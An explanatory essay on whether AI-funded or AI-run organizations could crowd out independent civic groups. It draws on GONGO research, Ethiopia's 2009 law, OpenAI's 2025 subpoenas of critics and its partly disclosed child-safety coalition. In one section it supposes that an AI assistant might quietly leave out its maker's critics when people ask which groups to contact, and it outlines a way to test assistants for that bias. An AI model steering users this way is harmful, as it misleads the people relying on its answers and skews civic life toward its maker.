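# Could AI-funded or AI-run organizations crowd out independent human groups?

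## What government-organized groups are and what crowding out means

A government-organized non-governmental organization (GONGO) presents itself as a civic group, but a government set it up or sponsors it to serve the government's aims. GONGOs hold conferences, collect signatures, apply for grants and ask to speak at hearings, much as charities and residents' associations do. The term became established in the late 1980s, though governments had been founding such groups for decades. A government with enough GONGOs can fill much of civic space, the legal, financial and public room in which people form groups, recruit, speak and press officials.

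Part of this takes a state, because only a state can ban a rival group or jail its chair. But much of it is ordinary office work, such as writing statements, answering mail, maintaining a website and signing up for speaking slots. AI systems can now do much of that work cheaply. Could a sponsor without government backing, such as a company, a rich person or conceivably an AI system acting with little human direction, fill civic life with loyal groups in the same way? And if it did, would independent groups be worse off?

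An independent group is a civic group whose members, or the leaders they choose, set its aims and can go against a funder's wishes. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy democracies, similarly describes civil society organizations as non-market, non-state bodies in which people organize themselves.

### How a GONGO differs from other groups

Hasmath, Hildebrandt and Hsu (2019), in *Conceptualizing government-organized non-governmental organizations*, define a GONGO as an organization that began at the government's behest and is led by people the government chooses. They offer this working definition in place of the scholarly debate over whether GONGOs are "real" NGOs, which they think is unhelpful. The definition does not mention government funding. CARE UK, an aid charity, got 46 per cent of its funding from public sources in the year to June 2015, but Hasmath and his colleagues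 do not class it as a GONGO because nobody in government founded it.

They are also wary of putting too much weight on a group's origins. The March of Dimes, an American health charity, began in Franklin Roosevelt's White House to fight polio and later became independent. So they sort groups by both their origin and the strength of their current ties to government, which can change. A government-founded group with strong ties is the prototypical GONGO, and if the ties weaken it becomes a "spun-off" one. A group founded by private citizens is a grassroots NGO while its ties are weak and a "government-influenced" NGO once they grow strong. This last change matters for sponsors of any kind, because a sponsor who can win over an existing group doesn't need to found a new one.

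Hasmath and colleagues then compare GONGOs with ordinary NGOs by where each gets its power.

| Source of power | Ordinary NGO | GONGO |
|---|---|---|
| Material: size, budget, the means to get more | Public and private donors, fundraising | Government sponsorship |
| Symbolic and interpretive: the standing to make statements and to explain what facts mean | The public tends to accept its word as legitimate | Closeness to government can compromise its word, above all in liberal democracies |
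| Geographical reach | Anything from local to international | The same |
| Political standpoint | Its own values and beliefs | The government's values and beliefs |

A company or a wealthy person could easily match the money a government gives a GONGO, but would find it harder to give the group standing. In a country where people expect civic groups to keep their distance from power, a group with a visible sponsor loses some authority, so the sponsor has a reason to hide its role. In China, a link to the state can help instead. The China Youth Development Foundation used its connection to the Communist Youth League to raise its standing with the people it served. A private sponsor probably has no equivalent to offer. However, Hasmath and colleagues note that the general public may not be able to tell GONGOs and NGOs apart.

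### Naím's charge

The best-known complaint against GONGOs comes from Moisés Naím, then editor in chief of the magazine *Foreign Policy*. Writing in the Washington Post, in *Democracy's Dangerous Impostors* (2007), he argued that in many countries of the former Soviet Union government-backed groups were "crowding out and muddling the voices of the country's legitimate civil society." His example was Kyrgyzstan, where an Association of Non-commercial and Nongovernmental Organizations ran a national petition asking President Askar Akayev, in office since 1991, to stand again. (The newspaper version dates the petition to 2003; the magazine version, Naím's *What Is a GONGO?*, has 2004.)

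The charge contains two claims, and one can be true without the other. Muddling means that outsiders can no longer tell who speaks for whom. The Kyrgyz petition is a decent example, because a president who wants another term can present it as the wish of civil society. Crowding out means that other groups lost something, and the petition alone is no evidence of this. Independent Kyrgyz groups might have shrunk in those years, or they might have carried on as before.

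Naím considered some GONGOs harmful but called others benign or irrelevant. He noted that democracies have them too, including the National Endowment for Democracy, which the US government funds and on whose board he sat. He argued from examples and did not measure what independent groups lost. Twelve years later, Hasmath and colleagues wrote that GONGOs were likely to reshape global civil society, but that it "remains to be seen" whether they would do so by squeezing out NGOs or by adding to the variety.

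### What an independent group needs

A workable list of what a group needs, and could therefore lose, has five items: permission to exist, money, people's time, attention from officials and the public, and credibility.

Organizations that monitor civic space use lists much like this one. EU SEE (2026), a project that issues early-warning alerts on civic space, tracks fundamental freedoms, the legal framework, resources, a responsive state, a supportive public culture and a secure digital environment. The Civil Society Organization Sustainability Index, which FHI 360 (2024) describes, covered 82 countries between 1997 and 2023 and scored each one yearly on seven dimensions, including legal environment, financial viability, advocacy and public image. Neither list has a separate heading for people's time, though the index's "organizational capacity" probably comes nearest. Time still belongs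 on any list for this question, because a group that relies on volunteers can't survive losing them, even if it can survive a bad year for grants.

Civic groups bring up money more than anything else. According to Capacity4dev, a European Commission website for development work, EU SEE sorted 1,218 recommendations from 54 country reports that it published in 2025. EU SEE (2026) found that resources came up in 38.3 per cent of them, fundamental freedoms in 27.4 per cent, a responsive state in 24.1 per cent, the legal framework in 21.8 per cent and supportive public culture in 16.5 per cent. One recommendation can fall under several headings. The emphasis on money matters because a private sponsor can supply or divert it, though it can't repeal anyone's freedom of assembly. But the recommendations are requests to governments and donors, and people ask for what they think the listener can give,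 so the percentages don't rank what kills groups. The United States also cut its foreign aid in 2025, so some of the groups asking for money had lost it to a budget decision rather than to a rival group.

### Four forms of crowding out

Crowding out happens when sponsored groups cause independent groups to lose the ability to operate, find resources, get a hearing or set their own aims. The cause is hard to establish because each kind of loss leaves different evidence and can have other causes, whether or not they involve wrongdoing.

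Exclusion means that a group is not allowed to operate or to take part in consultations with officials. It usually leaves written records, such as a refused registration, a closure order, or an application that a committee postpones year after year. Officials do most of this with state power and could do it even if no sponsored group existed. To call it crowding out, one would want evidence that the sponsored group played a part, for instance where a rule allows only one association per field and a loyal association already holds that place.

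In displacement, an independent group stays legal but loses money or members to a sponsored rival. Good evidence would be grant records showing that the same donors switched, or membership that falls where a sponsored rival opens but holds steady in similar places without one. Growth in the rival's budget is not enough. According to a figure cited by Hasmath and colleagues, about 40 per cent of the 800 million dollars that the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria spent in China before it left in 2013 went to GONGOs. Independent groups could probably have used some of that roughly 320 million dollars, but the figure does not establish displacement because it leaves out who else applied and what they would have received.

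A group is drowned out when it speaks but its intended audience doesn't hear it. The evidence has to come from the listener's side, such as officials responding to fewer of the group's points than before, reporters no longer calling, or sponsored speakers taking limited speaking slots while independent ones wait. The volume of messages is weak evidence, because an official who receives a thousand near-identical letters may well ignore all of them. Lost credibility can have the same effect as drowning out. If the public learns that several citizens' groups were fake and starts to doubt the rest, people may stop believing an honest group even though it can still speak.

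Capture happens when a sponsor comes to set the agenda of a group that other people founded. It is the hardest case to see from outside, since the number of groups stays the same and the captured group's budget may even grow. The signs are campaigns that stop after a grant arrives, positions that shift toward the funder's, and board seats for the funder's people. None of these is conclusive, because funders pick groups they already agree with and groups sometimes change their minds. Whether the group has ever turned its funder down, and what happened to it afterwards, is more telling.

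### Why a count of sponsored groups is not enough

A large number of sponsored groups is not evidence that independent ones have shrunk. The UN Human Rights Council in Geneva is a useful example because people have counted the groups there with some care. NGOs with "consultative status" at the UN may address the Council, and China has sent a growing number of groups to do so.

In *China's efforts to block civil society access to the United Nations*, Viana David (2025) found that Chinese GONGOs registered to speak 13 times in 2018 and 289 times in 2024. The statements they delivered rose from five to 82. Viana David has a stake in the matter, because he works for the International Service for Human Rights, which trains activists to use the same forum. Even with this rise, Chinese GONGOs delivered only about one NGO statement in 25 in 2024. The total number of NGO slots stayed roughly level,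 at 2,100 to 2,400 a year, while registrations from NGOs of every kind grew by about 1,000 annually. The six-year increase in Chinese GONGO registrations equals a little over a quarter of one year's general growth, so most of the competition for slots would have existed without it. The Council also set new limits on NGO speakers in its general debates, and a coalition of NGOs that Viana David quotes put the loss of slots at over 50 per cent in some cases between 2020 and 2023.

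The number of written submissions alone doesn't show that GONGOs crowd out other groups. When the UN committee on women's rights began its latest review of China in 2021, it received 13 submissions, none of them from Chinese GONGOs. At the main stage in 2023 it received 82, of which 41 came from GONGOs or groups that looked like them. Submissions from other groups also rose, from 13 to 41. The two stages are not strictly comparable, but the sponsored submissions did not stop others from arriving. Whether they drowned out the others depends on whether committee members read those with less attention, which the counts don't measure.

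GONGOs can also crowd out critics at a particular meeting even when their average share of statements is low. The International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) looked at the 2024 session in which the Council adopted the outcome of its review of China's rights record. Chinese GONGOs took five of the ten NGO speaking slots. A share of one statement in 25 over a year still leaves a critic of Beijing plenty of chances to speak, but losing half the slots at the meeting about China is much more serious, and it is about the clearest sign of crowding out in the Geneva record.

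Independent participation fell over the same period. The UN human rights office told ICIJ that the involvement of Chinese human rights defenders in UN work had dropped to a record low. Fear of prison explains much of this drop, and the 22-fold rise and speeches by loyal groups may explain little of it. Chinese authorities detained the activist Cao Shunli in 2013 as she set out for a training course in Geneva, and she died in March 2014. Hong Kong's 2020 security law made it a crime to collude with foreign forces.

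The number of GONGOs depends on the criteria used. ICIJ examined 106 groups with UN status from mainland China, Hong Kong, Macau and Taiwan and judged 59 to be GONGOs. Viana David also counts 106 China-based groups but thinks nearly all of them qualify. ICIJ did not treat compulsory supervision by a government department as enough, whereas he accepts administrative affiliation to a state or party body as one indicator among several. In 46 of the groups ICIJ examined, leaders also held government or party posts, but only ten groups took more than half their money from the Chinese state. Control came through leaders more often than through majority funding, so checking the accounts alone would have missed most of it, which is useful to know when considering private sponsors.

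### Sponsors without a state

Two older terms, "front group" and "astroturfing", describe ways that private sponsors hide their role. A front group, which companies have long used, is an organization that conceals or plays down the sponsor who created or controls it. Astroturfing means presenting a sponsored campaign as spontaneous support from ordinary people. A front group may consist of a few lawyers and claim no popular following, and a company may astroturf without a front group by paying people to write in as concerned neighbours. Not every GONGO is a front group, since some are open about their ties. Of the 106 groups that ICIJ examined, 53 pledge loyalty to the Communist Party on their websites or in official documents.

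AI can be involved in several ways that people often confuse. An AI-funded group gets its money from AI companies, from people who made their fortunes in AI, or, hypothetically for now, from an AI system that controls money. Its staff may all be human and may never use a chatbot. As with any funded group, the questions to ask are who chose its leaders and whether they can say no to the funder.

An AI-assisted group uses AI tools under human direction. A tenants' association that starts drafting its letters with a language model becomes AI-assisted but remains as independent as before. A front group could use the same tools to produce more letters, so an observer can learn very little from a group's use of AI about who is in charge.

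In an AI-run group, AI systems make the day-to-day decisions, such as which hearings to attend, what to demand there and whom to recruit, regardless of who the legal officers are. The money could come from anywhere, including a software firm, a church or the group's own members. Such a group is harder to place on the scheme of Hasmath and colleagues, because doing so requires identifying who leads the group and who appointed them. If the human officers only sign what the system gives them, the power to refuse a funder belongs to whoever configures the system, who may be the funder.

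## Which methods need state power

A method that governments use with GONGOs needs state power if it would fail for a sponsor that has money, staff and writers but cannot license, ban, tax, prosecute or compel anyone. Refusing a group permission to exist needs state power, because a residents' association could ignore such a refusal from a company. A petition from a dozen loyal groups would work about as well without state power.

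The table gives the result for the main methods. Some entries in the last column are judgment calls because one method can cause several kinds of loss.

| Method | What it does | What it rests on | Form of crowding out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing registration | Stops a group from operating legally | State power | Exclusion |
| Allowing one group per field | Gives a loyal group the only legal place | State power | Exclusion |
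| Compulsory membership or dues | Gives a loyal group members and income it did not have to win | State power | Displacement |
| Limits on foreign funding | Cuts critics' income or pushes them off certain topics | State power | Exclusion |
| Prosecution, travel bans, asset freezes | Removes leaders and frightens others | State power | Exclusion |
| Grants paid from taxes | Keeps loyal groups running and tempts others | Money, which state power keeps coming | Displacement, capture |
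| Reserved seats in consultations | Decides in advance who speaks for a constituency | Control of the consultation | Exclusion from that forum, drowning out |
| Filling speaking slots at international forums | Uses up limited time | Admission, then numbers | Drowning out |
| Founding loyal groups | Adds voices that look independent | Money and staff | Drowning out, displacement |
| Statements, letters and petitions | Presents the sponsor's view as the public's | Staff and volume | Drowning out |
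| Attacks on critics' reputations | Makes honest groups less believable | Staff and volume | Drowning out |
| Gifts and board seats | Wins over a group that other people founded | Money | Capture |

### Methods that fail without the state

Control through registration takes three steps. A law makes registration compulsory, an official decides who qualifies, and the police or courts act against anyone who operates without it. A private sponsor has no equivalent of that enforcement. In China, as Hasmath and colleagues describe, a group has generally needed a government body to sponsor it before it could register, so an office that dislikes a group's aims can stop it by declining. Government-organized NGOs (GONGOs) find registration easier. Democracies register groups too, and a tax office can deny a group charitable status, but people without that status can still meet, publish and attend hearings.

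A one-group-per-field rule lets a government use a loyal group as grounds for refusing others. Under China's 1998 regulations on social organizations, the registration office could turn down a new association if a similar one already existed in the area and the office saw no need for another. A government that registers its own association first can then keep others out of the field without judging their aims. This is the only method on the list in which founding a GONGO directly excludes another group. If a company founded ten groups in the same field, an independent group could still open there.

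When membership is compulsory, a loyal group doesn't have to recruit. Italy's labour law of 1926, under Mussolini, recognized a single union for each category of workers and let it collect dues from everyone in the category, including people who had never joined. A rival union had to persuade workers to pay a second set of dues. An employer can pressure its own staff to join an association it likes, but it can't pressure anyone else this way, and its staff can quit.

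When a government prosecutes and jails particular people, it also warns others. According to RFK Human Rights' *Political space continues to shrink a year after elections in Ethiopia*, Ethiopian authorities held the blogger Zelalem Workagegnehu for nearly two years before convicting him under the anti-terrorism law in April 2016. They used his Facebook posts and conversations as evidence that he had ties to a banned opposition group. Governments can also punish people without convicting them. Carnegie's *Civil Society Under Assault* describes how Egyptian authorities have imposed travel bans and asset freezes on human rights groups. A company can frighten a critic by suing her, but it can't imprison her or ban her from travelling.

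Limits on foreign funding leave a group legal but take away money it depends on. They work because many groups in poorer countries rely on grants from abroad and can't easily replace them. One likely reason, given in *Donor Responses to Civil Society Repression*, is that people may prefer to give to organizations that work on health, education or poverty, so a group with a contentious cause may find few donors at home. Foreign donors may also pull back further than the law requires. *Are Donors Really Responding?* (2023), which used data on every country that received aid between 1981 and 2012, found that donors scaled back after governments passed laws against NGOs.

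### Ethiopia's 2009 law

Ethiopia imposed a funding limit of this kind in February 2009 through the Charities and Societies Proclamation, which ICNL, a centre for non-profit law, calls the country's first comprehensive law on the subject. In 2008 the country had 127 rights-based NGOs, most of them dependent on foreign donors, according to the Ethiopian Human Rights Council's *OPEN Report* (2011). Researchers have since studied which groups remained after the limit took effect.

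The law treated a domestic group that got more than 10 per cent of its budget from abroad much like a foreign one. The Heinrich Böll Foundation, which is close to Germany's Green party, wrote that the law effectively prevented such groups from working on human rights, democracy, gender or conflict management. The foundation later closed its Ethiopian office.

Ten per cent is a tighter limit than it may sound, because a group could take only one dollar from abroad for every nine it raised at home. Suppose a group had a budget of 100,000 dollars, with 90,000 from foreign donors. If it kept working on human rights and couldn't raise more at home, it could accept only about 1,100 dollars from abroad, and its budget would fall by almost nine tenths. Alternatively, it could keep the foreign money by switching to another subject.

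*Who Survived?* (Dupuy, Ron and Prakash, 2015) is a case study of the result in Ethiopia. Most local human rights groups disappeared, as did most "briefcase" NGOs, sham organizations that exist mainly to collect foreign grants. The survivors either rebranded or moved out of the forbidden subjects. The number of registered local NGOs fell by about a quarter, from 2,275 in 2009 to 1,701 in 2011, while the number of international NGOs fell from 266 to 262.

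The fall of a quarter in the number of NGOs is a poor measure of the harm. It overstates the harm by including briefcase NGOs, whose disappearance probably did the public no harm, and understates it by leaving out groups that stayed on the register by giving up human rights work for, say, well-digging. The losses by kind of group are better evidence, because they were heavy among the groups the law targeted.

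A case study of one country has no comparison group, so other events in Ethiopia in those years could explain part of the change. But an ordinary shortage of grants would not obviously have pushed the surviving groups out of the forbidden subjects in particular. Later events also point to the law as a cause. Ethiopia replaced it in 2019, and the new proclamation removed the ban on rights work by foreign-funded organizations, according to Modern Diplomacy's *Ethiopia’s Civil Society at a Crossroads* (2025). ICNL's *Seven Years On*, a policy brief based on case studies of several types of organization, found that the change restored access to foreign money and gave groups more confidence to operate.

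A government can pass a fairly good law on associations and still target people by other means, so Ethiopia's law doesn't establish how free its groups are now. Modern Diplomacy warned in August 2025 that proposed amendments could undo the gains. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), from the international human rights federations FIDH and OMCT, describes the country's rights defenders as under attack.

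The study is strong evidence that a state can exclude independent groups, but weaker evidence about GONGOs, because the law would have had much the same effect without any GONGOs in Ethiopia. The law did push the surviving groups towards the role a GONGO plays. The Heinrich Böll Foundation complained that civil society had in effect been left to carry out the government's development policies. A private sponsor that wanted the same result would have to persuade each foreign donor to leave, or outbid them.

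### Taxes, seats and speaking slots

Some methods work without state power but work better with it. Grants are the simplest example. Anyone with money can fund a loyal group, but a government can do it year after year without persuading donors, because taxes are compulsory. It can also pressure other people to give. Hasmath and colleagues name two Chinese GONGOs that rely entirely on government funding, the Chinese-Africa People's Friendship Association and the Beijing NGO Association for International Exchanges. They also cite research in which Chinese GONGOs received "donations" from officials and government offices whose supervisors had pressed them to give.

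This kind of support can leave a group bad at raising money elsewhere. The same two associations would like to raise private funds but lack the expertise. Groups funded by a private sponsor might well develop the same weakness. A large company hardly needs the power to tax to fund civic groups, since many of them run on less than it spends on a conference.

Only whoever runs a consultation can reserve seats in it. The Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference, an advisory body that meets alongside the legislature, sets aside places for official mass organizations such as the All-China Women's Federation. An independent women's group cannot win one of those seats by being more popular. A company can reserve seats only in its own consultations. It can choose which charities sit on its advisory council and then tell the press that it has consulted civil society, but it can only lobby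 the people who decide who testifies before a parliament.

State power can help groups gain admission to international forums, but they don't need it to fill speaking slots after that. At the UN, a committee of member states considers applications for consultative status, so governments on the committee can help friendly groups in and keep critical ones waiting. A company has no vote there. Once admitted, a group needs only people, travel money and someone who registers on time. Chinese GONGOs took five of the ten NGO slots this way at the 2024 Geneva session on China's rights record.

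The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), a security body whose members include Russia, the Central Asian states and the United States, is more open to NGOs. Its rules exclude groups that use or condone violence but otherwise admit civic groups broadly. Peyrouse argues in *Unmasking GONGOS as Agents of Illiberalism* that this openness has made the OSCE's human rights meetings a key target for GONGOs. Their delegates spread disinformation there, answer criticism by pointing to other countries' faults, dismiss critics as tools of the West, and try to discredit independent activists in front of the diplomats.

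This matters because, for many civic groups, OSCE meetings are among the few places where they can question government representatives directly. Still, tactics like these can spoil a meeting without taking away any independent group's turn to speak. To show that GONGOs crowded others out in Warsaw, one would want a count like the one for Geneva, with the number of speakers from each side and the number left waiting.

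A private sponsor could use most of these tactics at an open forum by recruiting delegates, giving their organizations plausible names and paying for their flights. But it could not reproduce the state's threat of punishment. An activist from an authoritarian country who speaks at the OSCE may have to go home to a government that can jail her, and a hall full of delegates loyal to that government reminds her of the risk.

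### Where repression is light

The most useful evidence for judging private sponsors would come from countries with many GONGOs and little repression. If independent groups there lose money, members or attention, the GONGOs are probably responsible, and groups sponsored by a company could have a similar effect. If the independent groups lose nothing, repression probably causes most of the losses in other countries.

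The evidence is thin. Hasmath and colleagues give several examples of state-linked groups in freer countries, but they use them to build a classification and do not measure what happened to rivals. Germany subsidizes six foundations aligned with its political parties, which Hasmath and colleagues regard as an important part of German civil society. In the United States, the Points of Light Foundation began under the first President Bush and became independent after he lost office. In Malaysia, a government-organized NGO named Azam did useful development and environmental work. Independent groups don't appear to have been squeezed out in any of these three cases, but the cases weren't chosen to test for that, so they might not show it even if it happened.

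A 2002 study cited by Hasmath and colleagues described Jordanian NGOs under royal patronage as infiltrating and controlling the rest of civil society. But Jordan also regulates its NGOs closely, so, as in China, the effects of state-backed groups are hard to separate from the effects of state restrictions. The same difficulty arises elsewhere, because GONGOs are most common where governments also restrict other groups.

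The effects may be weaker in free countries. Hasmath and colleagues think that groups with government ties thrive partly because other groups have hardly anyone besides the state to fund them. Where foundations, members and small donors also give money, a group that loses one source can look for another. This is a hypothesis, and it would fail if one private sponsor supplied most of the money in a field.

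### OpenAI's subpoenas

Private organizations can't prosecute, but they can use some of the state's power to compel by going to court. A subpoena is a legal demand for documents or testimony. In an American civil lawsuit, lawyers for either side can send one to people or groups outside the case, and a judge can punish a recipient who ignores it. In 2025 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, subpoenaed several of its critics in this way.

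In the lawsuit, Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder who had become a competitor, sought to stop the company's conversion from a structure under non-profit control to a more conventional for-profit one. OpenAI counterclaimed that he was harassing it. Many non-profits also opposed the conversion for their own reasons, and OpenAI suspected that Musk was behind some of them. NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025) reported that by mid-October OpenAI had subpoenaed at least seven non-profits critical of the company.

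Encode, a group with three full-time staff, had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments. It had also worked on SB 53, a California bill on transparency and whistleblower protection at large AI companies. A sheriff's deputy served its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, with a subpoena from OpenAI at his home during dinner. OpenAI later published its nine requests to Encode. *OpenAI #15*, by the blogger thezvi, a harsh critic of the company's tactics, reproduces them all.

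Six of the nine requests concern Musk, Meta (another competitor) or an attempt to buy OpenAI, including whether Musk had helped to found Encode or given it money. The other three are broader. One is for the identity of every funder, with amounts and dates, another is for all documents about OpenAI's governance, and the last is for all documents and communications about SB 53 or its possible effect on OpenAI.

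OpenAI justified the subpoenas by saying that knowing who paid its critics mattered to the public and to its own defence. The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions* reported that the company's attorney, Ann O'Leary, described the aim as "transparency in terms of who funded these organizations" and whether those backers held stakes in OpenAI's competitors. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said that Encode had inserted itself into a live lawsuit without fully disclosing its funding, and that subpoenas were a routine step. In response to the complaint about SB 53, he said that lawyers ask for "all" documents as standard and then negotiate the request down. He also said that OpenAI had not opposed the bill and had only commented on how to fit it with other standards.

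The groups said they had no ties to Musk. Calvin said that Musk did not fund Encode and had never spoken to it. Tyler Johnston, the founder and only employee of The Midas Project, a watchdog that was also subpoenaed, said he would gladly have answered a question about Musk. *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI — then the subpoenas came* (Field, 2025) reports that he also said the group had taken in less than $75,000 the previous year, implying that Musk was unlikely to be a backer. The San Francisco Foundation, which also received a subpoena, had told OpenAI's representatives months earlier that it had no relationship with Musk.

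Michael Page, a former litigator who once worked at OpenAI and later campaigned with several of the subpoenaed groups, gave a more technical reply. He accepted that the counterclaim gave OpenAI a right to information from outsiders about Musk's alleged harassment, provided the requests were narrow and well founded. But he wrote that Encode's brief had already included funding information, and that three other recipients, including The Midas Project, had not filed a brief. The recipients had all publicly opposed the conversion.

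The question about Musk's money was fair, because a competitor who secretly pays for a citizens' campaign is running a front group, and outsiders have good reason to want to know. But that doesn't explain why OpenAI needed Encode's correspondence about a state bill. A magistrate judge who had earlier let OpenAI look into Musk's takeover bid also had doubts about breadth, and said the court was reconsidering after seeing how much the company was trying to obtain. *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role* (Koenig, 2025) reports that at the end of August the judge blocked further discovery on the bid and on Meta's role for the time being.

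It is harder to say whether OpenAI meant to intimidate anyone. The journalist Timothy Lee thought it plausible that the company had hired aggressive lawyers and failed to supervise them, though he didn't consider that much of an excuse. Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great" and that the company should avoid becoming "a frightening power."

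The burden on the groups is clearer than the motive. Encode's lawyers worked for free, which Calvin said saved it thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. Johnston said every insurer he approached for legal cover turned him down, at least one explicitly because of the dispute between OpenAI and Musk. Sources were also at risk, because a full answer to the subpoena would have given OpenAI The Midas Project's confidential conversations with former OpenAI employees. Even an unsuccessful demand for such material may discourage future sources from talking.

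Still, a subpoena is much weaker than a ban. It requires an existing lawsuit and some connection to it. The recipient can object, as Calvin did, and he says OpenAI never answered his objection. The power to subpoena also ends when discovery closes, which is the stage of a lawsuit in which the sides gather evidence. Kwon wrote in October 2025 that discovery had closed. Musk later lost the case, according to the University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost*.

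The groups stayed legal and kept talking. California's governor signed SB 53. OpenAI completed its conversion, but only after the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained 20 concessions from it, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by the company's critics that was still publishing in September 2026. Johnston has kept giving interviews about the affair, including one described in Landymore's *OpenAI Representatives Are Going to Critics’ Houses With Threats and Demands*. The subpoenas pressured these groups but did not crowd them out, because no sponsored group loyal to OpenAI took their place.

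A state official has more freedom to issue subpoenas than a private party. In August 2026 the Alabama Attorney General (2026) subpoenaed OpenAI about an intrusion the month before at the AI company Hugging Face, and he did not need to be in a lawsuit with OpenAI to do so.

The gap could narrow if legal work becomes cheap for only one side. Samuel Hammond, a policy writer whom thezvi quotes, worries that AI companies will soon have many AI lawyers that nobody else can use, and that court cases could come down to who has more computing power. A company could then send detailed demands to a hundred small groups for what it now costs to send them to a few. The groups could use AI to respond if they had tools as good as the company's, but they would still have to search their own files and worry about their sources.

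### Platforms, banks and AI assistants

Companies can also hurt a group without going to court by refusing to serve it, as when a social media platform removes its accounts. In August 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who studied political advertising on the site. The company said their browser extension collected users' data without permission, while the researchers said Facebook was trying to silence work that made it look bad. The researchers lost a source of data and a way to reach people, but they kept their jobs, their website and the attention of journalists.

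Removal from a platform hurts a group most when it has no other way to contact its members. A neighbourhood association that exists only as a Facebook group could disappear overnight, while one with a mailing list would lose some reach and perhaps a few weeks of work.

A bank or payment company can do more damage, because nearly every group needs an account and a way to take donations. In December 2010 Visa, Mastercard and PayPal stopped handling donations to WikiLeaks, which had begun to publish secret American diplomatic cables. WikiLeaks later said the blockade had cost it 95 per cent of its revenue, and it suspended publishing for a time. This is about as close as private companies have come to banning a group, though they acted while American politicians were condemning WikiLeaks, so it isn't a pure case of private power. WikiLeaks survived by finding other channels, including bitcoin.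 An ordinary tenants' union would have fewer sympathizers abroad, but it could try another bank, which would have no particular reason to refuse.

AI assistants are the chokepoint that AI companies control most directly. Someone who asks a chatbot which groups help tenants in her city may get three names, and any other group loses a possible member without knowing it. If the assistant's maker preferred groups it funds, or left out ones that criticize it, the effect could build up slowly over millions of such questions. No case of this has been documented.

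Deliberate omission by an assistant would also be hard to prove. A group that an assistant never mentions has no decision to appeal, unlike a banned group, which gets a letter it can take to court. The omission may also be unintentional, since a small association with an old website leaves little for any model to learn from. An outsider could test for bias by putting the same question to several assistants many times and comparing the answers with a public register of groups. If one company's assistant kept leaving out the company's critics while the others named them, the omission would be hard to explain as an accident.

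A group that an AI assistant leaves out of its answers can still operate, and people can find it through a search engine, a rival company's assistant or a neighbour. This protection depends on people having alternatives and using them. If most people in a town asked the same assistant about everything, a new group left out of its answers would lose many potential members, even though it would remain legal.

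## How money founds, steers and displaces civic groups

A sponsor that can't ban its rivals can found a group, pay one that other people founded, or draw away the donors, staff and allies that rivals need. AI companies have already founded and paid civic groups. It is harder to tell whether they have drawn support away from rivals. Research on charities mostly doesn't support the common assumption that a dollar won by one group is lost to another.

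### The Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition

The best-documented case of an AI company founding a civic group began with a vetoed bill. In 2025 Common Sense Media, an American child-advocacy group, co-sponsored a California bill to restrict children's access to AI chatbots. Lobbyists for OpenAI and other technology companies opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in October, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*. Common Sense Media then turned to a ballot initiative, which lets Californians vote directly on a proposed law if its backers collect enough signatures.

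OpenAI responded with its own ballot measure. CalMatters (2026), a non-profit news site, reported that OpenAI's version largely reflected existing law, while the Common Sense version included new bans on children's use of certain AI systems. Under both measures, whichever got more "yes" votes would win, so a parent who voted for both could have helped the weaker one cancel the stronger.

The vote never took place. On 9 January 2026 Common Sense Media and OpenAI announced a merged measure, the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. It would have required AI companies to identify which users were children, stop targeting advertising at them and submit to independent safety audits. The state attorney general would have enforced it. Common Sense Media (2026) said it had written the measure, and it welcomed OpenAI's support. Its founder, Jim Steyer, said that competing measures would have confused voters.

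Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, told KQED that Common Sense Media was an appealing partner because voters, lawmakers and parents found the group credible. OpenAI could pay for a campaign, but families were suing it and blaming ChatGPT for suicides, so parents had little reason to trust it on child safety. It needed a partner's standing, which Hasmath and colleagues list among an ordinary NGO's sources of power.

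The day before the announcement, three OpenAI lawyers had set up a political committee called the Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition to campaign for the measure. The San Francisco Standard, a local news site, uncovered this and most of what followed in a 1 April 2026 report. *OpenAI Built a Child Safety Coalition* (Zukas, 2026), a hostile post on a VPN company's blog, relays the details most fully. The Wall Street Journal had reported in January that OpenAI pledged $10 million to promote the act. The Standard called the coalition "entirely funded" by OpenAI, according to Gizmodo's *Group Pushing Age Verification Requirements for AI*.

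OpenAI disclosed its role to the state. OpenAI's *Statement of Members* (2026), a form in California's campaign records dated 22 January, includes the words "sponsored by OpenAI" in the committee's name. Ann O'Leary, the attorney who defended OpenAI's subpoenas as a way of learning who funded its critics, signed the form. Anyone who looked up the committee could have found the sponsor, but a small charity's director who gets an email from a coalition of parents probably won't search campaign records before replying.

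The emails gave such a director little reason to search. In February, child-safety groups received emails asking them to back an initiative "sponsored by Common Sense". OpenAI's name appeared only in the legally required small print on an attached flyer. In March, groups received a second round of emails asking them to endorse general principles on AI and children, this time without that disclosure. The coalition launched publicly on 17 March and listed 14 member organizations, but neither its home page nor its membership page mentioned OpenAI.

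Two of the 14 resigned when they learned who was paying. A third said it first heard of the connection from the Standard's reporter. One non-profit leader described "a very grimy feeling" and called the emails misleading, but stopped short of calling them lies. Josh Golin, who runs the children's advocacy group Fairplay, had declined to join after discovering OpenAI's involvement. The emails also named some state legislators' offices as collaborators, but those legislators said they had not discussed any bill with the coalition.

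Some retellings claim more than this. Wilkins's headline, *Nonprofit Research Groups Disturbed to Learn That OpenAI Has Secretly Been Funding Their Work*, describes OpenAI as paying the non-profits themselves. The groups lent their names, but the reporting doesn't show that they took any money. Gizmodo and Zukas both suspect that OpenAI wanted age checks because its chief executive, Sam Altman, has a stake in the success of another company that sells identity verification. That is a conflict of interest, but OpenAI makes a chatbot for millions of teenagers, which is reason enough to want a say in the rules.

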